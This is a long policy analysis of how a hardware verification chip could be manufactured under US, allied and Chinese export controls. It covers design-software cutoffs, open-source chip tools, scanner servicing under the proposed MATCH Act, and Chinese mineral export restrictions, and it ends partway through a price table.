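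Export controls are harder to enforce on design software than on scanners because software is easy to copy. The Bureau of Industry and Security fined Cadence $95 million for illegally exporting design tools and technology to organisations on the Entity List. Cadence admitted that employees of its Chinese subsidiary had knowingly supplied developers of supercomputers for China's military and nuclear weapons programmes. A state could also use pirated tools, but designing a security chip with software that an unknown person had modified would be risky.

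### The 2025 cutoff

In May 2025, the US government stopped the three main suppliers from selling design software to customers in China, even for the oldest nodes. BIS sent each supplier a private letter, known as an "is informed" letter. Cadence and Siemens received theirs on 23 May and Synopsys on 29 May. Some smaller toolmakers also received notices, according to The Edge Singapore.

Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Takes Aim at Chinese Semiconductor Industry With Novel Export Controls Approach* (2025) notes that the letters treated the whole of China as a military risk, whereas BIS had typically used such letters to restrict sales to named organisations. The letters covered everything in 3D991 and in 3E991, the matching entry for technical know-how. Suppliers needed a licence if any party to a transaction was in China, or was a Chinese military user anywhere.

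Customers immediately lost access to some downloads and updates, but their existing licences still worked. Caixin Global (2025) reported that by 29 May nobody in mainland China could download Cadence's software, and that Siemens had suspended downloads and updates. Kirkland & Ellis confirms that the letters did not affect installed copies, but says that suppliers could not provide updates, patches or other services.

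Synopsys received its letter just after publishing its quarterly results, and the same day it suspended its financial forecasts for the next quarter and the full year (Synopsys, 2025). Siemens said on 4 June that it had restricted access to the affected software and technology and was working with people in both countries to limit the damage (*A statement from Tony Hemmelgarn*, 2025). China accounted for about 16% of Synopsys's revenue and 12% of Cadence's, so the suppliers had strong reasons to want the letters withdrawn.

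On 2 July, BIS told Synopsys that it had rescinded the restrictions, effective immediately. Siemens announced the next day that it had restored full access and resumed sales and support. Cadence said in a securities filing quoted by Export Compliance Daily (2025) that it was also restoring access. The cutoff had lasted about 40 days for Cadence and Siemens, and 34 for Synopsys, and it ended as part of a trade deal. Kirkland & Ellis had linked the letters to negotiations over China's rare earth minerals and suggested that the US government might retract them if relations improved.

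The letters had no node threshold, which is their most worrying feature for a verification chip. A team designing a 130 nm security chip lost the same services as one designing a 3 nm processor. Siemens's customers lost services too, despite the company's German ownership, because the business that supplied them was in the United States. Even if the published rules require no licence for a mature design today, its designers therefore have little assurance that they can renew their tools next year.

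The letters were much less effective at stopping work already under way. A team with a valid licence could have kept working throughout the 40 days. If the cutoff had continued, a team halfway through a three-year licence would have had about 18 months to finish its masks. That should be enough for a chip based on existing circuit code, provided nothing went badly wrong. A new team without a licence would have had to use other tools from the start.

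Some commercial effects outlasted the restrictions. In September 2025, Synopsys told investors that the restrictions had disrupted new chip projects in China, one of several reasons it gave for poor sales of licensed circuit blocks. The threat of another cutoff returned in October, when President Trump announced that the United States would control exports of "any and all critical software" to China from 1 November. The two governments reached a truce before the measure took effect.

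There is no good evidence that the United States restricted chip design software again in 2026. Hart's *US Extends AI Export Controls to Chip Design Software* (2026) reported new controls in September but did not identify a rule. The rule that BIS published on 19 November deals mainly with remote access to AI chips and with the manufacture of advanced processors. None of the four changes listed in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) concerns design software.

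### Chinese design tools

Empyrean, the largest Chinese EDA company, had about 6% of its home market in 2020, while the three foreign suppliers had more than three-quarters. It offers a full set of tools for analogue chips, which process continuously varying signals. When it prepared to sell shares in 2022, Empyrean said its circuit simulator supported processes down to 5 nm and its other analogue tools supported 28 nm. But a verification chip is mostly digital, and Empyrean's digital range was much less complete, so these figures do not mean that it could take a digital 28 nm chip from code to masks.

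Other companies cover some of the gaps. GigaDA sells software for synthesis and for placement and routing, while X-Epic and UniVista specialise in checking designs before manufacture. In March 2023, Huawei said that it and Chinese partners had developed design tools for 14 nm and above and would finish testing them that year. If the tools work as described, they would be more than sufficient for a verification chip. Huawei has not published a comparison that would let outsiders judge them, such as working chips made from the same design using Chinese tools and American ones.

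Reinsch and Junusova, in *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*, find that American companies still dominate design software but are slowly losing market share. They consider workforce shortages and export-control enforcement problems more pressing threats to the United States than Chinese efforts to replace American tools. The design-software industry's trade group helped pay for the report.

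BIS added Empyrean to the Entity List in December 2024. Chinese customers can still buy its products, as they can those of the listed toolmakers. China's remaining difficulty is probably making design tools from several companies work together and getting a fab to approve them for sign-off. For one modest chip at 65 nm, a government could assign engineers from the fab and the software companies to work through those problems. At 28 nm, they would have more layout rules to meet and less margin for timing errors.

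### Open-source tools and the chips they have produced

Open-source design tools are harder to cut off, and each party can inspect the code. Yosys handles synthesis, and OpenROAD turns the resulting list of gates into a routed layout. OpenROAD began in 2018 with funding from DARPA, the US military's research agency. KLayout displays and checks the finished layout.

These tools also need a process design kit (PDK). Most fabs share their kits only under a confidentiality agreement, but a few have published them. Google and the American foundry SkyWater released a kit for a 130 nm process in 2020, and GlobalFoundries followed with one for 180 nm in 2022. The German research institute IHP has published another at 130 nm. A Chinese fab can't simply manufacture a layout drawn for SkyWater, so the open kits are most useful for showing what the software can do.

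An early example is Raven, a small processor chip that the American company Efabless designed with open tools and had manufactured on a commercial 180 nm process. It worked at 100 MHz. Efabless later ran a Google-funded programme that put many people's designs on shared SkyWater wafers. Each design got about 10 mm² inside a standard frame containing a processor and external connections.

The first batches had hold-time errors in that frame. Signals arrived too early in the circuit that configured the chip's pins, so some pins could not be set correctly. Engineers made many of the chips usable by measuring the errors on each one and adjusting its settings to compensate. Adjusting chips individually is acceptable for an experiment, but not for millions of verification chips. Later versions of the tools and the frame fixed the problem.

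Basilisk is the closest comparison with a verification chip. A team from ETH Zurich and the University of Bologna designed it in IHP's 130 nm process, using open-source tools from code to layout. It has a 64-bit processor that can run Linux, about 2.7 million gate equivalents and an area of 34 mm². It runs at 62 MHz at its normal voltage and 102 MHz at a higher one. Even if a digital signature took 5 million clock cycles, a chip at 62 MHz could produce 12 a second.

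Basilisk suggests that open tools would make the chip larger than estimated earlier. At Basilisk's density, Earl Grey's 4.1 million gate equivalents would occupy about 52 mm² instead of 30 mm². Adding 30 mm² of SRAM to replace the flash gives 82 mm². A 200 mm wafer would then yield about 220 good chips, so ten million chips would take 45,000 wafers instead of 29,000. A fab processing 40,000 wafers a month would still need only a little over a month to make them. Some of the extra area comes from IHP's larger gates rather than the software.

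China has its own open-source project, iEDA, which covers placement, routing and some timing and power analysis. Its developers reported in 2023 that they had used it to send three designs for manufacture at 110 nm and 28 nm, ranging from 700,000 to 1.5 million gates. This is the best public evidence that open tools can lay out a chip at 28 nm, but iEDA did not include the layout checks, so it could not fully replace commercial software.

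At 65 nm, the main obstacle is approval by the fab. OpenROAD can already work with TSMC's 65 nm process if the user has the confidential files, and the Chinese foundry ICsprout has published a design kit for a 55 nm process. But a fab usually writes its layout rules for commercial checkers such as Calibre, so engineers would have to translate hundreds of rules for KLayout and test the translation on layouts with known errors. A party that owns its fab can at least order this work, while an outside customer would need the fab to agree to it.

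Open tools are also weaker at generating the test patterns that find faulty chips after manufacture. At the 88% yield assumed for the example chip, about one in eight would be faulty, so the test has to be thorough. Interference between neighbouring wires affects timing more at 28 nm, and OpenSTA lacks the detailed analysis of it that commercial sign-off tools provide. A cautious team without those tools would leave wider timing margins and run the chip more slowly. The lack of open mask-correction software affects both nodes, so a state would need a Chinese or foreign commercial tool, or an existing copy, for that step.

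### Which circuit blocks can move between fabs

Design teams get circuit blocks in two forms. A soft block is code that a team can synthesise for any fab. A hard block is a finished layout that works with only one process. Much of a security chip consists of soft blocks, but several of the other parts depend on the fab.

| Block | Dependent on the fab? | Foreign licensors include | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
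| Processor core | No | Arm | Ibex or another RISC-V core |
| Cryptographic engines | No | Synopsys, Rambus | OpenTitan |
| SRAM | Yes | Arm, Synopsys | The fab's own memory compiler |
| Fuses for keys | Yes | Synopsys, eMemory | The fab's own fuses |
| Flash | Yes | SST, owned by Microchip | A separate flash chip |
| Random-number source | Partly | Synopsys, Rambus | A design built from ordinary gates |
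| Fast data links | Yes | Synopsys, Cadence | Chinese licensors, or slower links |

Arm, a British company, licenses the most widely used processor designs. Its history with Chinese customers shows the risk of relying on a foreign licensor. Arm suspended work with Huawei in May 2019 after BIS put Huawei on the Entity List, then resumed supply after concluding that its main designs were of British origin. In 2022, Arm concluded that US and British export controls prevented it from selling its fastest server cores to Alibaba. A small security core would fall below the performance thresholds in those controls, but an Entity Listing could still interrupt supply or support.

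RISC-V avoids most of this dependence. It is an open standard for the instructions a processor executes, and anyone can design a core that follows it without paying for a licence. Earl Grey uses Ibex, an open-source RISC-V core that began at ETH Zurich. The parties could read every line of its code, which would be difficult to arrange with a confidential Arm design. Whether US export rules can apply to published designs is a separate legal question.

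OpenTitan provides the cryptographic engines and many of the defences against tampering, but its published code is not enough to manufacture a chip. OpenTitan's Earl Grey chip design also needs analogue circuits for its clocks, power supply and physical sensors. OpenTitan publishes a model of how these circuits behave, but the real circuits depend on the manufacturer. Each party would have to design its own circuits and convince the other that they were safe.

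Memory is the most demanding of the ordinary hard blocks. A memory compiler is a program that generates an SRAM layout of the required size, using storage cells tuned to the fab's process. Established fabs normally have memory compilers available, often licensed from Arm or Synopsys, and SMIC can also get them from Chinese suppliers. The open-source compiler OpenRAM works with SkyWater's 130 nm process, but adapting it to another fab requires designing new cells and testing them in silicon.

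A team without a memory compiler could build memory from ordinary registers, but a one-bit register occupies about six gate equivalents, or 8.6 µm² at 65 nm, compared with 0.57 µm² for an SRAM cell. The 10 million cells that replace Earl Grey's flash would take up more than 120 mm² instead of about 8 mm². The team would do better to keep the software on a separate flash chip and load only a small part of it at a time, as Ciani and colleagues did in their 22 nm prototype.

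The verification chip also needs to store a secret key, which should never leave the chip. Fuses are the simplest option at mature nodes, and many fabs supply them with the process design kit. The fab burns a different pattern into each chip by passing a current through selected links. An attacker with a good microscope may be able to see which links have blown, so designers often prefer antifuses, whose changes are much harder to see. Antifuses usually come from specialist licensors such as Synopsys or the Taiwanese company eMemory, which must qualify the design for each process. A party limited to its fab's fuses could encrypt the stored key and cover it with a shield of fine wires, though neither measure offers complete protection.

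A random-number source needs unpredictable physical noise as well as logic. Designers can get this noise from ring oscillators, which are loops of gates whose switching times vary slightly. The gates are ordinary ones, so the circuit is easy to move to another fab, but designers still have to measure the noise in finished chips across the full range of temperatures and voltages. The random-number source is also an attractive target for sabotage. In 2013, Georg Becker and colleagues described how altering the doping of a few transistors could make the output of Intel's random-number generator predictable while it still passed its own tests.

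The example chip only counts operations and signs reports, so it can use slow digital connections that need no licensed hard block. Reading all the traffic on a 400-gigabit link would require circuits that carry 50 or 100 gigabits a second on each lane, which companies normally design for 16 nm processes or finer. If a treaty required these circuits inside the verification chip, the design would no longer fit mature nodes and would fall under the controls that BIS wrote for advanced chips.

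## Keeping installed machines running if servicing is banned

A fab that owns every tool it needs to make a verification chip still relies on the toolmakers to keep those tools running. The Dutch and Japanese governments let ASML and Tokyo Electron maintain machines in Chinese fabs, including models they would no longer let the companies sell there. The MATCH Act (Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act) is meant to end this servicing, and some Chinese fabs could lose it as early as 2027. The effect on verification chip production depends on how long the machines last without their makers' help and which fabs the final law covers.

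### What the vendors supply

*Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, an analysis from the China and technology newsletter ChinaTalk, describes maintenance as constant work. ASML and Tokyo Electron station full-time staff at fabs to calibrate tools, replace worn parts and prevent breakdowns.

A DUV scanner gets its light from an excimer laser, which fires electrical discharges through a gas mixture containing fluorine. The gas degrades and the discharges wear away the electrodes, so the fab has to refresh the gas often and eventually replace the laser chamber. The main laser suppliers are Cymer, an American company that ASML owns, and Gigaphoton of Japan. The scanner's lenses last much longer, but years of intense ultraviolet light damage the glass and its coatings. The stages that carry the mask and the wafer also drift out of alignment.

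Etching tools cut the wafer with plasma, an electrically charged gas that also erodes the inside of the machine, so fabs regularly replace the chamber linings and the ring around the wafer. Other parts fail less often but are harder to copy, such as the electrostatic chuck, which holds the wafer in place with a voltage, and the radio-frequency generator that powers the plasma.

There is little public data on how quickly unsupported machines decline. The times below are rough engineering estimates for a busy machine in a fab with no spare parts.

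| What the vendor supplies | Effect of losing it | Time before it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Field engineers | Faults take longer to find and repair | Days after a serious fault |
| Calibration | Layers drift out of line and out of focus | Days to weeks |
| Laser gas | The light becomes weaker and less stable | Days to weeks |
| Laser chambers | The scanner stops | Months to two years |
| Water-handling parts (immersion only) | Bubbles, leaks and defects | Months |
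| Lenses | Exposures slow down and the image blurs | Years |
| Etcher rings and linings | Uneven etching and stray particles | Weeks to months |
| Etcher chucks and power supplies | The etcher stops | Months to years |
| Software updates | Known faults remain, and some diagnostic functions may stay locked | Often years |

Chinese fabs could cover several of these losses themselves. According to ChinaTalk, most of the field engineers are Chinese people whom the vendors or their subcontractors hired locally. They would still be in China after a ban, and the fabs could offer them higher salaries. But ASML sends some specialists from the Netherlands, whose skills would be harder to replace.

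Getting parts is the larger problem. Beijing RSLaser, a Chinese maker of light sources, might be able to replace Cymer and Gigaphoton. ChinaTalk also describes a flourishing trade in unauthorised parts, some of which other companies make from leaked designs. Neither RSLaser nor this trade would help much with a damaged lens.

Some unnamed experts cited by ChinaTalk think all the affected tools would be inoperable within a year. ChinaTalk itself doubts that Chinese fabs would stop, and experience with American tools supports that view. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA have been unable to service advanced Chinese fabs since 2022, but SMIC has kept making 7 nm chips. The fabs may have replaced some of those tools or found unofficial help. SMIC's continued production is weaker evidence about scanners, because ASML continued to service them.

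### Why older chips give a fab more time

Alignment errors from independent sources combine as follows:

total error² = scanner error² + other errors²

By the earlier rule of thumb, the total error can be about 17 nm at the 65 nm node and 9 nm at 28 nm. If the mask and the wafer contribute 6 nm, the scanner's share can reach about 16 nm at 65 nm and 7 nm at 28 nm. The error of an immersion scanner that starts at 2.5 nm could therefore grow to nearly three times that before the scanner became useless for 28 nm chips, and to about six times before it became useless for 65 nm chips. Advanced chips that need double patterning leave almost no margin.

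A dry scanner also tolerates more focus error than an immersion scanner. At the apertures in the earlier table, a dry 193 nm machine has about 1.5 times the depth of focus.

A worn scanner also gets slower. If ageing optics halve the light reaching the wafer, each exposure takes up to twice as long. That would be very expensive for a commercial fab, but the example order needs only about 61 days of one scanner's time. If engineers find a misaligned pattern before etching, they can also strip off the light-sensitive film and print the layer again.

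The small order also puts little wear on the laser. Suppose each exposure of a wafer takes 50,000 pulses and a laser chamber lasts 30 billion pulses. The 147,000 exposures for the 65 nm chip would use about 7.4 billion pulses, or about a quarter of one chamber's life. Light use doesn't make a machine last indefinitely, though, because its seals and electronics age even when it is idle.

### What the MATCH Act would restrict

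The bill would restrict certain equipment throughout China and nearly all equipment at certain facilities. It has changed a good deal since the original U.S. House draft, the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026). The main later text is the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), which the House Foreign Affairs Committee took up on 22 April.

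| Provision | Original House draft | Amended House text |
|---|---|---|
| Scanners restricted throughout China | All immersion models | All immersion models |
| Other equipment | Cryogenic etch, cobalt deposition and some packaging tools, and presumptively everything in 3B001, 3B002 and 3B993 | 3B001 and 3B002, but not the rest of 3B993 |
| Chipmakers singled out | SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Huawei and Hua Hong | SMIC, CXMT and YMTC |
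| Tools and parts for covered facilities | Refused | Normally refused |
| Servicing at covered facilities | Licence needed, with a policy of refusal | Licence needed, with no policy of refusal |
| Deadline for allies | 150 days, plus up to 90 | 240 days, plus up to 60 |
| Expiry | After five years | After five years |

For immersion scanners, the amended text uses the 3B993 definition without its overlay test. It would cover any scanner with a resolution of 45 nm or less under the BIS formula, including old models such as the NXT:1950i that fall just outside the present controls. It would not cover dry scanners.

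Rep. Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington State, is the bill's House sponsor. In *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, his office described the original bill as a ban on immersion scanners and cryogenic etch tools "for advanced and legacy chips". Cryogenic etching cools the wafer so that the machine can cut very deep, narrow holes, mainly for memory chips.

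On 16 April, Freifeld reported for Reuters that lawmakers had scaled back the bill but kept the China-wide restriction on immersion scanners. Among other provisions, they dropped the ban on cryogenic etch tools, as Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion* also notes. Making a verification chip doesn't require cryogenic etch tools. Dropping most of 3B993 matters more, because that entry includes inspection and heating equipment that a 28 nm line might use.

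The list of equipment could still grow. Both texts require US agencies to look each year for equipment and components that China and the other "countries of concern" don't make in high volume to the standard of the market leader. China probably doesn't make dry 193 nm scanners at that volume and standard. The amended text also requires the agencies to consider light sources, lasers and optics, as well as the chucks and power supplies used in etching. A later review could therefore restrict servicing or parts for a 65 nm line, even though neither text names dry scanners.

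#### Covered facilities

Under the amended text, a facility counts if it makes advanced chips in China. All facilities of Chinese toolmakers also count, as do those of SMIC, CXMT and YMTC, which the text identifies by citing a 2023 defence law. US end-user or end-use controls must already have applied to the company on 1 January 2026. The most natural reading includes SMIC's mature fabs, because the test depends on the company, not on which chips a particular building makes.

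The original draft went much further, covering any facility that had ever belonged to one of the five named chipmakers or worked at its direction. It also covered fabs whose owners had joint-development or similar agreements with Chinese toolmakers. Fabs often work with toolmakers to test new machines, so this second provision could have included most of the Chinese chip industry.

Both texts exempt existing fabs in China that belong to companies based elsewhere, such as TSMC's in Nanjing. That exemption would not help China make its own verification chip, because China doesn't control those fabs.

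#### Servicing and spare parts

Both House texts define servicing to include installation, calibration, repair, training, software updates and help with adjusting a process, whether provided in the fab or remotely.

The amended text is less strict about servicing than about parts. ASML could apply for a licence to repair a scanner at SMIC, with no presumption that the US government would refuse. But sending a part to the same fab counts as an export, which the government would normally block. BIS could therefore approve an engineer's visit but refuse the laser chamber needed for the repair.

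#### The deadline for allies

The bill gives the Netherlands, Japan and other countries that make restricted equipment a fixed period to adopt controls with the same practical effect as American ones. If a country does not, the US Commerce Department must extend American controls to equipment from that country.

It could do this by ending Dutch and Japanese exporters' current exemption from the foreign direct product rule. The bill also lets the department claim jurisdiction over foreign machines with any amount of controlled American content, or restrict the use of American components. For example, the department could forbid Cymer from supplying lasers for scanners going to China. According to ChinaTalk, companies that defy the rules could be fined, have assets seized or lose access to American technology.

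A clause in the amended text provides that nothing in the text directs US agencies to adopt unilateral controls that allied controls don't match in practice. The clause seems designed to protect American toolmakers from foreign competition, but an administration that wanted to avoid a fight with the Netherlands could try to use it as an escape clause.

#### The Senate bill

Senators Pete Ricketts, Andy Kim, James Risch and Chuck Schumer introduced the Senate version of the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* on 13 April 2026. ChinaTalk considers it substantively identical to the House version, but with more emphasis on positive incentives for allies. Its servicing provisions, however, seem closer to the original House draft. PolicyRisk's summary describes annual reports on whether both exports and servicing at covered facilities require licences under a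 policy of denial. The bill would also require US agencies to publish their lists of covered equipment and facilities within 60 days.

### Where the bill stands

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the amended bill by 36 votes to 8 on 22 April, according to BillTrack50. In July, lawmakers moved to add it and two other chip-control measures to the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports China's objections. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) notes that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill by 15 October.

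Reports from early December differ. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) relayed news on 3 December that Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, supported adding a group of chip bills to the defense bill. Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) included the MATCH Act in that group and described Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval was needed.

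Five days later, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, considered the bill too broad and said it might slip to 2027 if Congress could not amend it in time. Both accounts could be accurate, since lawmakers can agree to include a measure before they settle its wording. As of 8 December 2026, the MATCH Act was still a proposal.

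The allies' deadline is also uncertain. Faisal gives the original draft's 150 days but describes the amended text's softer licence requirement for servicing. If the president signed the bill on 31 December, 150 days would end in late May 2027 and 240 days in late August. A fab could stockpile parts in that time. If its masks were ready, it could also make the entire example order before either deadline, since the wafers take only two or three months to pass through the line.

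### Would a servicing ban work?

Supporters of the MATCH Act want to close the gap between American controls and those of US allies. *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), an endorsement by the Washington advocacy group FDD Action, makes this its main argument for the bill. American toolmakers already have to stay away from advanced Chinese fabs, while their foreign competitors earn money there. Fedasiuk and Torres of the American Enterprise Institute emphasise that the machines need regular specialist maintenance. If they are right, a servicing ban would degrade the scanners China has already bought, which a sales ban cannot do.

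The Dutch government objects to the United States deciding what Dutch companies may export. Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the proposed MATCH Act "disproportionate and unacceptable" and planned to raise it with President Trump (Faisal, 2026, *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act*). Dutch trade minister Sjoerdsma was due in Washington for talks in the second week of December. European trade commissioner Maroš Šefčovič also wants allies to agree on controls through consultation.

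ASML has a large financial interest in the outcome because China provides about a fifth of its revenue. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk. 凤凰网's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026) reports ASML's argument that a blockade would backfire by speeding up China's development of its own equipment.

In *Lithography War*, @lithos_graphein argues more specifically that China would learn to build its own scanners from abandoned ones. Fabs would have a strong reason to let local companies take their machines apart and copy the components. A few hundred stranded scanners would also give those companies paying customers and working machines to test their parts on. This seems plausible for lasers, seals and electronics, but less convincing for lenses, because measuring a finished lens doesn't show how to make the glass or polish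 it to the same accuracy. China is already working hard on scanners, so a ban might speed that work up only modestly.

ChinaTalk expects etching and deposition tools to be easier to replace, since Chinese technology there is already close to what advanced production needs, but thinks losing ASML's machines could set back advanced Chinese chipmaking for years. A servicing ban could seriously damage China's production of AI chips for several years and still leave it able to make simple chips.

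The ban would also depend on allied governments enforcing it. In 1982, according to ChinaTalk, the Reagan administration tried to stop European companies from working on a Soviet gas pipeline, but European governments told them to carry on, and the United States withdrew the sanctions a few months later. The comparison isn't exact, because Washington has negotiated with the Dutch and Japanese governments for years, and both have tacitly accepted some use of American jurisdiction to stop chip tool smuggling.

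### What would happen to the example chip

Of the five chipmakers in the original draft, SMIC and Hua Hong are the most relevant to a treaty. Like SMIC, Hua Hong and its sister company Huali make chips at nodes from 65 nm to 28 nm. Of the other three, two make memory and Huawei concentrates on advanced processors. China has other mature-node foundries, including Nexchip and ICsprout, which neither House text names.

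The table shows the main effects the amended House text would have if the foreign suppliers' governments adopted it or the United States enforced it against the suppliers.

| Where China makes the chip | New tools and parts | Servicing |
|---|---|---|
| 65 nm at SMIC | Normally refused | Licence needed |
| 65 nm at Hua Hong or another mature foundry | No new limit on dry scanners, unless a review adds them | No new limit on dry scanners, unless a review adds them |
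| 28 nm at SMIC | Normally refused | Licence needed |
| 28 nm at Hua Hong | Immersion scanners normally refused, with some parts depending on the review | Licence needed for immersion scanners |

China could therefore avoid most of the bill's effects by making a 65 nm chip outside SMIC, in a fab with no advanced production. The original draft would have made that harder, because it covered Hua Hong and might have reached other foundries through their work with Chinese toolmakers. Moving production of a 28 nm chip to another fab would not avoid the controls on immersion scanners.

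Filling the order would take very few working scanners, even without servicing. Suppose a badly worn machine processes 50 wafers an hour, runs a third of the time and produces half as many good chips per wafer as expected. The next table gives the time to make 10 million chips under those conditions.

| Version | Exposures needed | Time on one worn scanner |
|---|---|---|
| 65 nm, one scanner printing every layer | 294,000 | About two years |
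| 65 nm, dry 193 nm scanner printing ten layers | 84,000 | About seven months |
| 28 nm, immersion scanner printing every layer | 67,000 | About five and a half months |

One working 193 nm scanner would therefore be enough for either version, provided older machines printed the coarser layers of the 65 nm chip. It would be sensible to keep a second scanner ready in case the first broke down.

Fabs could also dismantle some scanners to repair others. On the pessimistic assumption that a full set of parts lasts only a year, ten scanners that were each halfway through that year when servicing stopped would have five machine-years left between them. If the fab ran one scanner at a time and could move parts freely, it could keep one working for about five years. In practice, some parts would age in storage, and lenses are very difficult to swap. But the 28 nm order would use less than half of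 one machine-year.

The Chinese government would have to reserve immersion scanners for making the treaty's verification chips, because SMIC would want to use its remaining scanners for AI processors, which are worth far more.

China could also make spare chips before its machines wore out. If 5% of the original 10 million chips needed replacing each year, a ten-year supply would be 5 million spares, which would take about 2,100 wafers at 65 nm. The spares would have the same circuit as the originals, so they would not fix a security flaw in it. If the parties discovered one, each side would need new masks and a production line that still worked.

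## China's restrictions on gallium, germanium and other minerals

The United States and its allies would have to make their verification chip under Chinese export controls, as China would under American, Dutch and Japanese ones. China requires export licences for gallium, germanium, antimony, tungsten and several rare earths, and it is the leading producer of nearly all of them. Its controls have raised prices sharply and left some buyers short. The controls are unlikely to stop anyone from making a simple silicon chip, because ten million verification chips would need only kilograms of these materials, which the world produces by the tonne.

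### The commerce ministry's announcements

China's Ministry of Commerce began with gallium and germanium, announcing in July 2023 that exporters would need a licence from 1 August to ship the metals and many of their compounds to any country. Every shipment needed a committed end use, which made it hard for traders abroad to rebuild their stocks, according to the U.S. Geological Survey's *Gallium* (2025).

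The ministry went further with Announcement No. 46 on 3 December 2024, the day after BIS issued its new controls on chipmaking equipment. 广西新闻网's *商务部：《关于加强相关两用物项对美国出口管制的公告》部分暂停实施* (2026) reprints the text. The first clause bans exports of dual-use items (goods with both civilian and military uses) to American military users or for military purposes. The second says the ministry will in principle refuse to license exports to the United States of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials such as synthetic diamond, and will check graphite exports more strictly. The ministry also threatens legal action against anyone, in any country, who passes Chinese-origin goods to American buyers in breach of these clauses.

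In November 2025, after Presidents Trump and Xi agreed on a trade truce in Busan, the ministry suspended the second clause until 27 November 2026. It left the first clause and the 2023 licensing system in force. By then it had also added several other materials to its controls:

| Start | Chinese control | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Licences for gallium and germanium | In force |
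| September 2024 | Licences for antimony and some superhard materials | In force |
| December 2024 | Ban on dual-use exports to the US military | In force |
| December 2024 | Ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| February 2025 | Licences for some tungsten products and four other metals | In force |
| April 2025 | Licences for seven rare earths | In force |
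| October 2025 | Licences for five more rare earths and some foreign-made goods | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

### What happened in November 2026

On 24 November 2026, the ministry extended its suspension of the ban on exports to the United States by two months, from 28 November to 27 January 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). It had already extended its suspension of the October 2025 rules in a similar way, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026).

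A Chinese trade researcher quoted in Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) called the extension a sign of "continued goodwill and flexibility". Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund was more cautious in Alaska Native News' *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), noting that the extension ends at about the same time as the trade truce, which is due to expire on 10 January. The day after the extension, the United States announced plans for a 20% tariff on Chinese goods, so buyers cannot count on the suspension lasting beyond January.

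The ban has been suspended for over a year, but this has made little difference to the gallium trade so far. Chinese customs data show no exports of gallium metal to the United States since June 2023. AsiaOne's *China approves first US gallium shipment since 2023, sources say* (2026) reports that China approved one shipment around the time of a Trump–Xi meeting in November 2026. The shipment was less than a tonne, at most about 5% of what American companies use in a year. Exports to other countries have also been erratic, ranging from more than 15 tonnes in October 2025 to three kilograms in April 2026. Nurmamat's *China resumes gallium exports to Japan after 4-month suspension* (2026) reports that China sent Japan no gallium for four months before resuming exports in mid-2026. The ministry can evidently cut off supply through ordinary licensing decisions, without announcing a ban.

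The clause on military users could cause a separate problem for an American verification chip. Some American mature-node foundries, including SkyWater and GlobalFoundries, make chips for the Defense Department. A Chinese licensing officer could treat such a foundry as a military user, or treat the verification chip itself as a military product because it enforces a security treaty. A purchaser could reduce the risk by ordering the chips through a civilian agency and having them made in a fab with no defence contracts.

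### Supply and prices

China's position is strongest in gallium. *Gallium* (Schnebele, 2026) puts China's share of primary production at 99%, with about 900 tonnes in 2025 compared with 6 in Russia and 3 in Japan. Primary gallium is the low-purity metal that refiners recover mainly as a by-product of turning bauxite into alumina, the raw material for aluminium. Other countries have bauxite, but most stopped recovering gallium because Chinese supply was cheap.

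The 99% figure overstates how dependent the United States is, because it leaves out recycling. The United States consumes only about 19 tonnes a year, and its imports of gallium metal more than doubled in 2025, to 25 tonnes, even though the Chinese ban was in force for most of the year. Canada and Japan, which mainly supply recycled gallium, were already the two largest sources. Germany provided 16% of American imports from 2021 to 2024, although it stopped primary production in 2016, so it must have been selling recycled metal or refining gallium produced elsewhere. Some of the gallium reaching the United States from these countries probably came from China originally.

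China also leads in germanium, but its share is less certain. Analysts often put it at about 60% of refined output. Tolcin (2026), in *Germanium*, gives no share because most producers don't publish their output and the available estimates are difficult to verify. Exports are better documented. In the first nine months of the year, China's exports of germanium metal fell from 36.7 tonnes in 2023 to 18.8 tonnes in 2024 and 7.5 tonnes in 2025.

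American buyers replaced some of the lost metal with germanium dioxide. Imports of germanium metal fell from 21 tonnes in 2024 to 7 tonnes in 2025, while the germanium contained in imported dioxide rose from 11 to 17 tonnes, so total imports fell by only 25%. Belgium, which has long been a major supplier to the United States, received about a quarter of China's 2025 exports of germanium metal. Belgian companies may have passed on some of that metal, but this is unproven because Belgium also refines and recycles germanium itself.

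There are clearer signs of trade through third countries for antimony. China supplied 66% of American antimony oxide imports between 2021 and 2024. Klochko (2026) reports in *Antimony* that American imports of the oxide still grew from 24,000 tonnes in 2024 to 39,000 tonnes in 2025, and that unusually large amounts arrived through Thailand and Mexico after the ban.

The next table compares average prices, with antimony and tungsten converted to dollars per kilogram. The tungsten prices come from Saloum (2026), in *Tungsten*, and are for the metal contained in concentrated ore.

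| Price per kilogram | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Change, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallium | $432 | $365 | $439 | $580 | +34% |
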